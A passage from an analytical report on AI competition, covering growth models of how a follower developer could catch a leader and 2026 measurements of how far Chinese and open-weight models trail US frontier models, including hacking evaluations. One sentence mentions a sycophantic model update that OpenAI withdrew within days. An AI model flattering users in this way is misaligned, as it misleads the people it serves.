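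Rarer feedback could favour the leader. If a person switches from 100 short exchanges a day to two long tasks, the developer gets two pieces of feedback instead of 100 and needs 50 times as many users to collect the same amount. It also has to work out which of an agent's many steps caused the success or failure.

Anthropic's lead is compatible with this argument, since Cloutier and colleagues attribute its revenue growth to coding and other agentic tasks. But programmers choose Claude because it is good at programming, so the model's quality could have attracted users without their data improving the model. Much of the most valuable work also takes place in companies whose contracts exclude training on their data by default. And developers have other sources of tasks. OpenAI commissions work from professionals, Cursor generates synthetic tasks, and Anthropic may train on its own employees'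 use of unreleased models. User data from agents could become more important than user data from chat has been, but no published figures compare user data with these alternatives.

### Deploying faster and deploying more widely

A developer deploys faster when it takes less time to release a model, learn from its use and release an improved one. It deploys more widely when more people use each version. A company can do one without the other, by releasing a new model every few hours to a modest number of customers, or by leaving one model unchanged for a year while a billion people use it. Slogans about the speed of AI deployment often combine the two.

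The best evidence that speed matters comes from Cursor, whose training method depends on users' recent reactions. Its engineers warn that older data would make training harder and more likely to push the model's behaviour too far in one direction. Large developers usually work on a slower cycle. GPT-6 Astra's training included some data as recent as 6 August 2026, four weeks before its release, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether this data came from users. Speed also helped OpenAI withdraw the sycophantic update within days, but OpenAI might have given the testers' doubts more weight if it had released the update more slowly.

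Evidence that wider deployment improves a language model is thinner. More users reveal more of a model's rare faults, much as driving more miles reveals more unusual situations on the road. Wider deployment also brings in more revenue, but gives competitors more chances to study the model and train on its outputs.

Cursor had both frequent updates and many users, and none of its published results separates the effects of the two. The company could separate them by training one copy of a model on all of the feedback and another on half of it, or by delaying the feedback for one copy by a day. Klein and colleagues varied the amount of data in this way for the search engine Cliqz, but no developer of a leading language model has published such an experiment.

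## Under what conditions can a follower catch a leader that keeps improving?

A follower catches an improving leader only if it improves faster for long enough. It might do so by adding compute more quickly, or by reproducing the leader's discoveries with much less effort than they originally took. Simple growth models show how large either advantage must be. The numbers in these models are illustrative unless a named source estimated them.

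### Two developers on the same curve

A follower that repeats the leader's progress exactly, but some months later, stays the same number of months behind whatever the shape of the progress curve. But the difference and the ratio between their capabilities depend on that shape.

| Shape of the curve | Capability gap | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant | Falls towards 1 | Constant |
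| Exponential | Grows | Constant | Constant |
| Hyperbola | Grows | Grows | Constant |

The hyperbola here is F = k/(T − t), where F is the leader's capability at time t, k is a constant and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. While progress follows this curve, a follower that stays exactly six months behind falls further behind in capability. The leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower two years before T, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before. Capability cannot actually become infinite, so the curve can describe only part of a developer's progress.

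Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies this reasoning to national economies. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if advanced AI makes growth accelerate, an early lead keeps widening. Forethought argues that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. The acceleration would also have to last a long time. On the simple hyperbola above, a country six months ahead of its only rival would reach 99% of their combined output only about two days before T.

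Two developers follow the same curve only if progress depends only on a developer's own capability. In practice, progress also depends on the date, because chips get cheaper and published methods improve. A follower may therefore take less time than the leader did to reach the same capability, or more time if it has far fewer chips.

### Less compute, growing at the same rate

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A developer whose methods are twice as efficient gets twice the effective compute from the same chips. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that the leader's grows G-fold a year, and that the follower always has R times less. The follower then has as much as the leader had L years ago, where Gᴸ = R, so

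L = ln R / ln G

The table gives the lag in months.

| Follower's deficit | Effective compute grows 4-fold a year | Effective compute grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times less | 6 | 3.6 |
| 10 times less | 20 | 12 |
| 100 times less | 40 | 24 |

Even a hundredfold deficit puts the follower only two years behind if the frontier grows tenfold a year. In the table, a follower that gets twice as much out of its chips shortens its lag by the same amount whatever its initial deficit, either 3.6 or 6 months depending on how fast the frontier grows.

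*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that the leaders' training compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year and that better methods add a further 2.8-fold. Together these give a realistic value for G of about 11.5-fold growth a year, at which a follower with a tenfold deficit is about 11 months behind.

That figure assumes the follower gets new methods as soon as the leader does. If new methods reached the follower six months late, its deficit would be 10 × 2.8^0.5, or about 17, and its lag would be nearly 14 months. The six-month delay adds only two and a half months to the lag because more than half of the growth in effective compute comes from chips rather than methods.

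Under this formula, the calendar lag can change without either developer gaining on the other, so a change in the lag is not enough to show a feedback loop. If growth in effective compute slowed from tenfold to fourfold a year for both developers, the lag would rise from 12 months to 20 over the following 20 months, even though the follower would still have a tenth of the leader's compute. A general speed-up would likewise shorten the lag.

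### Growing faster than the leader

With a constant deficit the follower never catches up. To do so, its effective compute has to grow faster than the leader's. If the follower's grows G₁-fold a year and the leader's G₂-fold, the deficit disappears after

T = ln R / ln(G₁/G₂)

years. With fivefold growth for the follower and threefold for the leader, a tenfold deficit closes in about 4.5 years. The follower would reach the leader's present level much sooner, in about 1.4 years, and spend the other three chasing what the leader had done in the meantime.

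The difference between these growth rates compounds, so over those 4.5 years the follower would have to raise its effective compute about 1,400-fold, against 140-fold for the leader. If methods improved 2.8-fold a year for both, the leader's physical computing power would be growing by only 7% a year and the follower's by 79%. Over the whole period, the follower would multiply its computing power by nearly 14, while the leader would add little more than a third. A gap this large closes this quickly only if the leader has almost stopped adding computing power or the follower's methods are improving much faster.

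Small differences in growth rate close gaps very slowly. A follower growing 11-fold a year would need 24 years to close a tenfold gap with a leader growing tenfold a year.

If the leader grows fivefold and the follower threefold, the lag begins at about 17 months and lengthens by nearly four months every year. For a feedback loop through revenue or data to produce this widening lag, the leader's advantage has to raise its own growth rate or lower the follower's. A loop that only multiplies the leader's compute by a constant factor lengthens the lag once, after which the lag stays constant.

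### When the leader's discoveries spread

Followers don't have to discover everything themselves. A spillover is knowledge that one developer produces and another obtains without paying its full cost, for example from a published paper or a newly hired engineer. Nelson and Phelps (1966) introduced the standard model of spillovers in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, a paper about education. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted productive innovations earlier than other farmers, and proposed that the technology in use moves towards the best available technology at a speed proportional to the gap between them. In their model, education determines what share of this gap closes each year.

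In this model, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate as the best available technology but never catches up with it. If it were improving faster, the gap would shrink, leaving less to copy, and its growth would slow until the two rates matched.

The follower in Nelson and Phelps' model invents nothing. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, added research of its own. In simplified notation, with A for the follower's capability and F for the leader's, their equation is

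dA/dt = rA + d(F − A)

Here r is the rate at which the follower would grow by itself, and d is the share of the gap that spillovers close each month. Let F grow exponentially at rate g, and write x for A/F, the follower's capability as a share of the leader's. Then

dx/dt = d − (d + g − r)x

and, if r is below g, x settles where the right-hand side is zero, at d/(d + g − r). Since the leader was at that level a fixed time ago, the lag settles too, at

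L = ln(1 + (g − r)/d) / g

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every six months, so g is about 0.116 a month, and the follower's own research would sustain half that growth rate. If spillovers close 10% of the gap each month, the follower settles at 63% of the leader's capability, about four months behind. If they close 5%, it settles at 46%, about 6.6 months behind. Without spillovers, the lag grows by six months every year.

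The results depend on the scale on which spillovers close the gap. The same progress can look exponential on one measure and linear on another, as METR's and Epoch AI's records show. If the leader instead gains a constant number of points a month and the follower gains half as many from its own research, the lag settles at 0.5/d months, where d is the fraction of the gap that spillovers close each month.

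| Share of the gap closed by spillovers each month | Lag if the measure grows exponentially | Lag if the measure grows in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 months | 5 months |
| 5% | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 1% | 17 months | 50 months |
| None | Grows by 6 months a year | Grows by 6 months a year |

The two columns nearly agree when spillovers are strong but differ widely when spillovers are weak. Nobody has established which scale is right, so a forecast for a leader that keeps nearly everything secret could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

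On both scales, the lag in the long run is never more than 1/d. A follower that closes a tenth of the gap every month ends up at most ten months behind, even if it does no research and however fast the leader moves. The same limit applies on any curve that keeps bending upwards. But it limits only the lag in time, and on the steep part of a curve like the one in Schmidt's scenario, ten months could mean an enormous difference in capability. The limit also requires d to stay the same, and a leader that sees itself pulling ahead has good reason to publish less and guard its methods more closely, which would lower d.

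Spillovers keep a follower close to the leader, but they can't put it ahead, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. To catch up, the follower's own research has to grow faster than the leader's, though spillovers can still shorten the time this takes. Suppose a follower has half the leader's capability and its own research grows at a rate 20% higher than the leader's. It would take 30 months to catch up without spillovers, but only about 13 with spillovers that close 10% of the gap each month.

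### Too far behind to copy

A developer without enough chips or experienced engineers may be unable to use a method even when somebody explains it. Tests of algorithms at different scales also suggest that some of the most important methods are worth much less on a small computing budget. The model so far makes copying easiest for the developers furthest behind, because they have the most to copy, but these limits mean that can't always be right.

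Benhabib and Spiegel therefore considered another version, in which copying becomes harder as the distance grows:

dA/dt = rA + dA(1 − A/F)

The follower now settles at a constant share of the leader's capability, 1 − (g − r)/d, only if d is larger than g − r. Otherwise its share falls towards zero. With the same illustrative growth rates as before, g − r is about 0.058 a month. At d = 0.1 the follower settles at 42% of the leader's capability, with a lag of about 7.5 months. At d = 0.05 it keeps falling further behind, whereas in the original version it would have stayed 6.6 months behind. The lag grows slowly, though, eventually by less than a month each year.

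Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data better fit the version in which a follower can keep falling further behind. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than the United States'. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only four countries were still below it.

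The study is evidence that a minimum level of skill can matter, and that followers can reach it. Most of the 27 countries that began below that level reached it by educating more people, while the leader kept improving. However, the threshold for a country adopting decades-old industrial methods is a poor guide to the threshold for an AI developer.

### How long could the leader stop?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a more detailed model to study agreements to pause AI development. It measures capability, F, on an index that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The follower's capability, B, changes according to

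dB/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − B, 0)

The first part is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at a and grows at rate γ as the follower gets more compute. Research also becomes more productive as the AI that helps with it improves, an effect described by the function φ. The second part is spillovers, which close a share δ of the gap each month and stop if the follower takes the lead. In the baseline, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year.

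This scenario assumes that the follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch the leader if the leader halted completely. Gan took both numbers from judgements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and chose the values of a and δ that reproduce them. With these values, spillovers in the model close 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supply 81% of the follower's progress, but nobody has measured either figure.

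Why should it take 12 months to cover a six-month lag? A simpler version of the model, with constant speeds, shows the reason. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG, where G is whatever remains of it. It reaches zero after

T = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. At the start, the follower is moving as fast as the leader was, mostly by copying. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own much slower research.

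The estimated share of the follower's progress that comes from spillovers therefore depends heavily on the assumed lead. With a catch-up time of 12 months, that share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

Compute matters most to a follower that can't copy. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no spillovers, would catch a leader that stopped improving in 4.4 months. The catch-up takes less than six months because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. By the same formula, a follower with half the leader's compute would need six months, one with a quarter would need eight, and one with a tenth would need about 11.

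A leader that doesn't halt is much harder to catch. In the same model, with equal compute and no spillovers, the follower's lag would shrink from six months to 2.7 months after a year, and to 1.9 months by the time the leader finished its 18-month run. On a longer run, the lag would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

The baseline follower is far weaker than that. By itself, it does research as fast as the leader could with 1.7% of its own compute. Gan finds that a leader that slows down can therefore stay ahead by using about 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

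A follower that overtakes the leader may not stay ahead. In one of Gan's cases, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it. The follower then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with all the compute it has accumulated and reaches the end of the index first.

A follower can also close the gap faster if both developers agree to pause while their compute keeps growing. A follower that broke the agreement immediately would need 12 months to catch the leader. After a year's wait it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither side's AI had improved during the pause. A measured capability gap is therefore a poor guide to catch-up time without an estimate of how much compute each side could use.

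In two other calculations in the paper, halving the spillovers lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The effects are modest because the follower can partly make up for lost spillovers with its own research, and vice versa. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the results help show what a lead depends on but don't predict how many months a real one would last.

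### A gap that closes while the lag grows

Many developers can't increase their spending at all. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training a model with a leader who starts with the same budget and raises it about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, both get 1.4 times as much compute per dollar from cheaper hardware, and the same 2.8-fold improvement in methods. Under the paper's scaling law, the avoidable part of each model's loss is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.155.

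If C₀ is the compute that both start with and K is a constant, the difference between their losses after t years is

K·(3.92ᵗ·C₀)^(−0.155) − K·(14ᵗ·C₀)^(−0.155)

because the small developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leader's about 14-fold. The difference begins at zero and grows to a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. Then it shrinks. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, yet the difference in loss is down to about 0.09, and it goes on falling towards zero. Diminishing returns eventually defeat even an exponentially growing advantage in money.

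Measured in time, however, the small developer falls almost six months further behind every year. After ten years, it has the effective compute that the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. The gap in loss still closes because the leader's latest years of progress hardly changed its loss. Whether that counts as catching up depends on whether a small difference in loss still affects anything people care about.

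### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, worked out which measures behave this way when two developers' effective compute grows at different exponential rates forever. They call a measure "meek" if the difference between the developers' scores eventually vanishes, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers the score. Both developers' scores approach the same limit, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero. A benchmark scored from 0% to 100% is one example.

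If a score has no upper limit and rises fairly regularly, the gap between leader and follower vanishes only when the score rises more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose the leader's compute grows b-fold a year and the follower's a-fold. If the score rises with log C, the gap grows by log(b/a) every year. If it rises with log log C, the gap settles at log(log b/log a). With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, about 11.4-fold for the leader and 3.8-fold for the follower, this is 0.60 in natural logarithms.

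Hardly any measure without an upper limit grows as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 when compute C goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. In practice, then, the question is usually whether a measure has an upper limit.

The same capability can often be measured both ways. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. In their example, a developer with a fixed budget is level with the frontier at GPT-4's release in March 2023, then follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The table shows the results of their formulas for three dates.

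| Years after the start | Frontier's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | Difference in success rate on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 22 percentage points |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 26 percentage points |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 3 percentage points |

After ten years, both developers' models almost always complete the one-hour task, so someone who only has such tasks has little reason to pay for the frontier model. But the frontier model can take on jobs more than 200 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues describe these as stylised estimates, and the frontier's horizon has recently been doubling about twice as fast as they assume. The gap in success rates also grows before it shrinks, and a follower could lose its customers or investors during those years.

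In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a faster computer has little room to do better against humans. It can still have an advantage against a chess program with less compute. Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern in reliability. A follower will eventually reach 99% on a task where that is good enough, but the leader's advantage never fades on a task where each further halving of the error rate is worth as much as the last.

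Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a follower's compute can maintain a lasting gap if a capability has no useful upper limit. If it has one, restrictions only delay the follower, as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. That growth doesn't require the leader's newest secrets, but it does require hardware or shared methods to keep improving.

Both papers' conclusions are less certain when it comes to competition. The theory of meek measures doesn't cover prizes that go to whoever is ahead, such as a contract for the best-performing model. A leader can win such a prize every time with an advantage too small to matter for anything else. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their result carries over unchanged to models that learn from their own attempts, because those models no longer approach a fixed target such as human text. Their own evidence on how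 training gaps have developed was inconclusive because they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute.

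## How far behind are the followers, and is the lag growing?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models from a couple of weeks to about eight months behind the best American ones. Most independent measurements fall between three and eight months. Together they fit a roughly constant lag better than a growing one, although the measured lag at any time depends heavily on which tests are used and how recently a follower released a model.

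Many of these measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through services the developer controls. Others compare Chinese models with American ones. The results are usually similar, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. One exception is Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released in December 2026.

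### From scores to months

To calculate a lag, researchers take the follower's best score on a given date, find when the frontier passed that score, and count the time since then. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day using its Capabilities Index (ECI). Between 2023 and the end of 2025, an American model led throughout, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, and was four months at its shortest.

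Developers improve their models in jumps, so a small change in the rule for calling two models level can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI counted two models as level if their scores were within one point. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, which was 1.5 points below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3. Epoch therefore measured the lag from o3's release in April, eight months earlier. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, it would have measured from the release of the next stronger American model. xAI's Grok 4 was clearly ahead by July, so the lag could have been up to three months shorter. The error range around Qwen3-Max's score was about 13 points wide, much larger than the 1.5-point gap.

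Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months. Both estimates favor the follower because they count an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would raise the May estimate to six months.

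The rise from 3.5 to four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Four months is well within the October interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. In October it averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each score level. In May it averaged the lag over days, which gives more weight to periods when no follower released anything better. The gap in points rose only slightly, from seven to eight.

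In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures a follower's lag from the first day a closed model matched or exceeded its score. Using a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, he found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the same model had no lag, because it was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

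### Eight months or two?

The longest recent estimate of the lag comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro shortly after its release in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI found the model closer in capability to GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

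CAISI's method resembles the one behind the ECI, but it estimates the difficulty of individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks. CAISI applied it to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

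The table shows why the two accounts differ so much.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions, public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME: competition mathematics, public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CTF-Archive: hacking challenges, public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language, private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles, mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

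DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on the first two tests, but far behind on both private tests. Public questions can leak into training text, and developers can also train their models on similar tasks until their scores rise. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its figure of four months may be too low. But the difference between public and private tests can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was also weaker at some kinds of work, and did badly on the public hacking challenges.

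CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar disagreement over another Chinese model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below even Opus 4.6. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

CAISI's figures also have weaknesses. Hacking and abstract reasoning carried two-fifths of the weight, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in each came from a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Mathematics counted for as much as hacking, but every model compared scored at least 90% on every mathematics test, so those tests hardly separated them. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could fairly conclude that DeepSeek V4 Pro was much less than eight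 months behind.

Test conditions also affect the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. In its July tests, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to stop them refusing dangerous requests. That is a sensible way to measure the models' capabilities, but it makes them look stronger at hacking than the versions most customers can use.

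CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. The statistical error is also small. The frontier gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 a month, so the 28-point error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score corresponds to about two weeks. Most of the uncertainty in the eight-month estimate comes from deciding which tests to include and how to weight them.

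### One model, very different lags

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Until then, officials in Washington had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

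Other measures gave longer lags for Kimi K3. Raschka puts it 95 days behind when its weights became public. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Phoenix, says Kimi K3 cut the lag from more than a year to about four months.

The answer depends partly on who chooses the tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted the results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. That is an impressive record, but a developer can choose which benchmarks to publish.

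The gap also depended on the kind of work. The front-end coding result came from blind votes by developers on which of two web pages they preferred. For expert knowledge work, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Fable 5 a lead of 92 Elo points, equivalent under the usual formula to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. On average, the strongest models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

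Kimi K3 was ahead at designing web pages, close behind on general indexes and far behind at hacking. An overall lag is an average of these gaps, and how to weight them is a matter of judgement. A government worried about cyberattacks, for example, should give web design little weight.

### The lag in hacking

Hacking has the most separate measurements of the lag. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023, and published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

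The shorter end of that range comes from 70 tasks, each testing a narrow skill. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on these, a lag of four months, and CAISI's tests gave the same result. On the simulated multi-step attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it used only a few of them. It also thinks its tests probably underrate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

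AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would keep pace with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models from April 2026. Those models had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Kimi K3's poor results later in July suggest the warning was justified. In October, a study summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model at hacking, was six to seven months behind.

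The lag therefore shrank and may then have grown again. The October study used different tests from AISI's, so the apparent growth might come from that difference. In September, Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a visual test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Specialised tests therefore often show lags of six or seven months, even when general indexes show three or four.

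### Release day and today

A lag measured in time grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. In Raschka's figures, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a little over seven weeks behind when Moonshot launched it in late October, 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model itself hadn't changed.

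Suppose a follower releases a new model every P months, and each one is L₀ months behind on the day it comes out. The lag then rises from L₀ to L₀ + P before dropping back, and its average is

L₀ + P/2

If releases came six months apart and each was 64 days behind when it came out, the lag would vary between about two and eight months and average about five. Two accurate headlines, one written on release day and the other just before the next release, could then give lags that differ by six months.

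Such swings can also make people see a trend that isn't there. Between late July and late October 2026, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released flagships. 佘 writes that people in China began to ask whether their country's models were finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro then rose to fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's main index.

The interval between releases may now get longer. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. By the formula above, a 12-month interval would raise the average lag of its models by three months, even if each model was as close to the frontier on release day as before. Other Chinese developers could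 fill some of the gaps with their own releases.

All of these figures compare released models. If a leader keeps a finished model private for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, the follower is three months further behind than the scores show. Epoch AI and Raschka both mention this problem. Leading developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, so the measured lag probably understates the real one, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

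### Percentages and points

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. Converting that gap to months requires knowing how fast the leader's score is rising. A 3% gap is almost four months of progress if the leader gains 10% a year, but about five weeks if it gains 30%.

Percentage gaps also mean little on scales without a natural zero, such as the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis scale that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in December, 8% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink that gap to 2% but leave the lag at 93 days.

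Differences in points avoid that problem, but their significance depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The average gap of eight ECI points in early 2026 was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI roughly equates five points with a doubling of METR's time horizon, which implies that the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could, a larger difference than a four-month lag might suggest.

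### A benchmark for every era

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think it is a mistake to measure all models with a single set of benchmarks, as Epoch AI and CAISI in effect do. Researchers design a benchmark to distinguish between the models of its time, but developers then work on it until nearly every model does well and people stop caring about it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, similarly estimates that the subjects people care about change every 12 to 18 months. It adds that benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to real use, citing Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent scores but was used by few people for agents.

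Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. At the start of each, a leading developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues tested each era's models on benchmarks from that era and found that the time open-weight models took to catch up halved from one era to the next.

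This is a useful description of how the lag moves, but it is weak evidence that the lag is shrinking. Three eras give only two comparisons, and the researchers say they chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. Most importantly, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. The leader had usually advanced by then, so a follower could reach that fixed target faster each time and still be just as far behind the frontier.

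For reasoning models, the estimated lag depends heavily on the benchmark. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, an essay from later that year, used a private benchmark and found that no open-weight model, including R1, had matched o1-preview on its tasks 11 months after that release.

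### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and on this line it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this very seriously and repeated the analysis for all 18 benchmarks and indexes that Artificial Analysis offered. The average lag was flat over the whole period, at just under five months.

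Much of the improvement came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately. That was a good reason to distrust the trend line, since the coding lag had little room left to shrink.

On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The flat average had implied a lag of about 150 days and the line had implied none, so the flat average was closer. This is a poor test of either, because Raschka used a different scale, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis built that index to compare models released years apart, whereas it changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from version to version. The result also depends on the date, since the line would have been closer on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days.

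The line also failed on its own index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Artificial Analysis expected the release of its weights to cut the gap between open-weight and closed models from 12 points to three, according to 佘. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by 4 December the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed ones. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis had changed the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model's October score on version 4.3.2, which had ten tests, while the current version, 5.0.1, has nine. The published figures don't show how much of the wider gap came from Anthropic's model and how much from the change in the index.

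Mozilla's report estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones on time horizon, with the closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. It also gives doubling times of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, the open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer results put the frontier's doubling time at about 3.6 months, and that difference of about two months is enough to reverse the forecast, so that the followers would slowly fall further behind.

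### Growing, constant or shrinking?

The most useful comparisons are between earlier and later results from the same group, even though most groups changed something in between.

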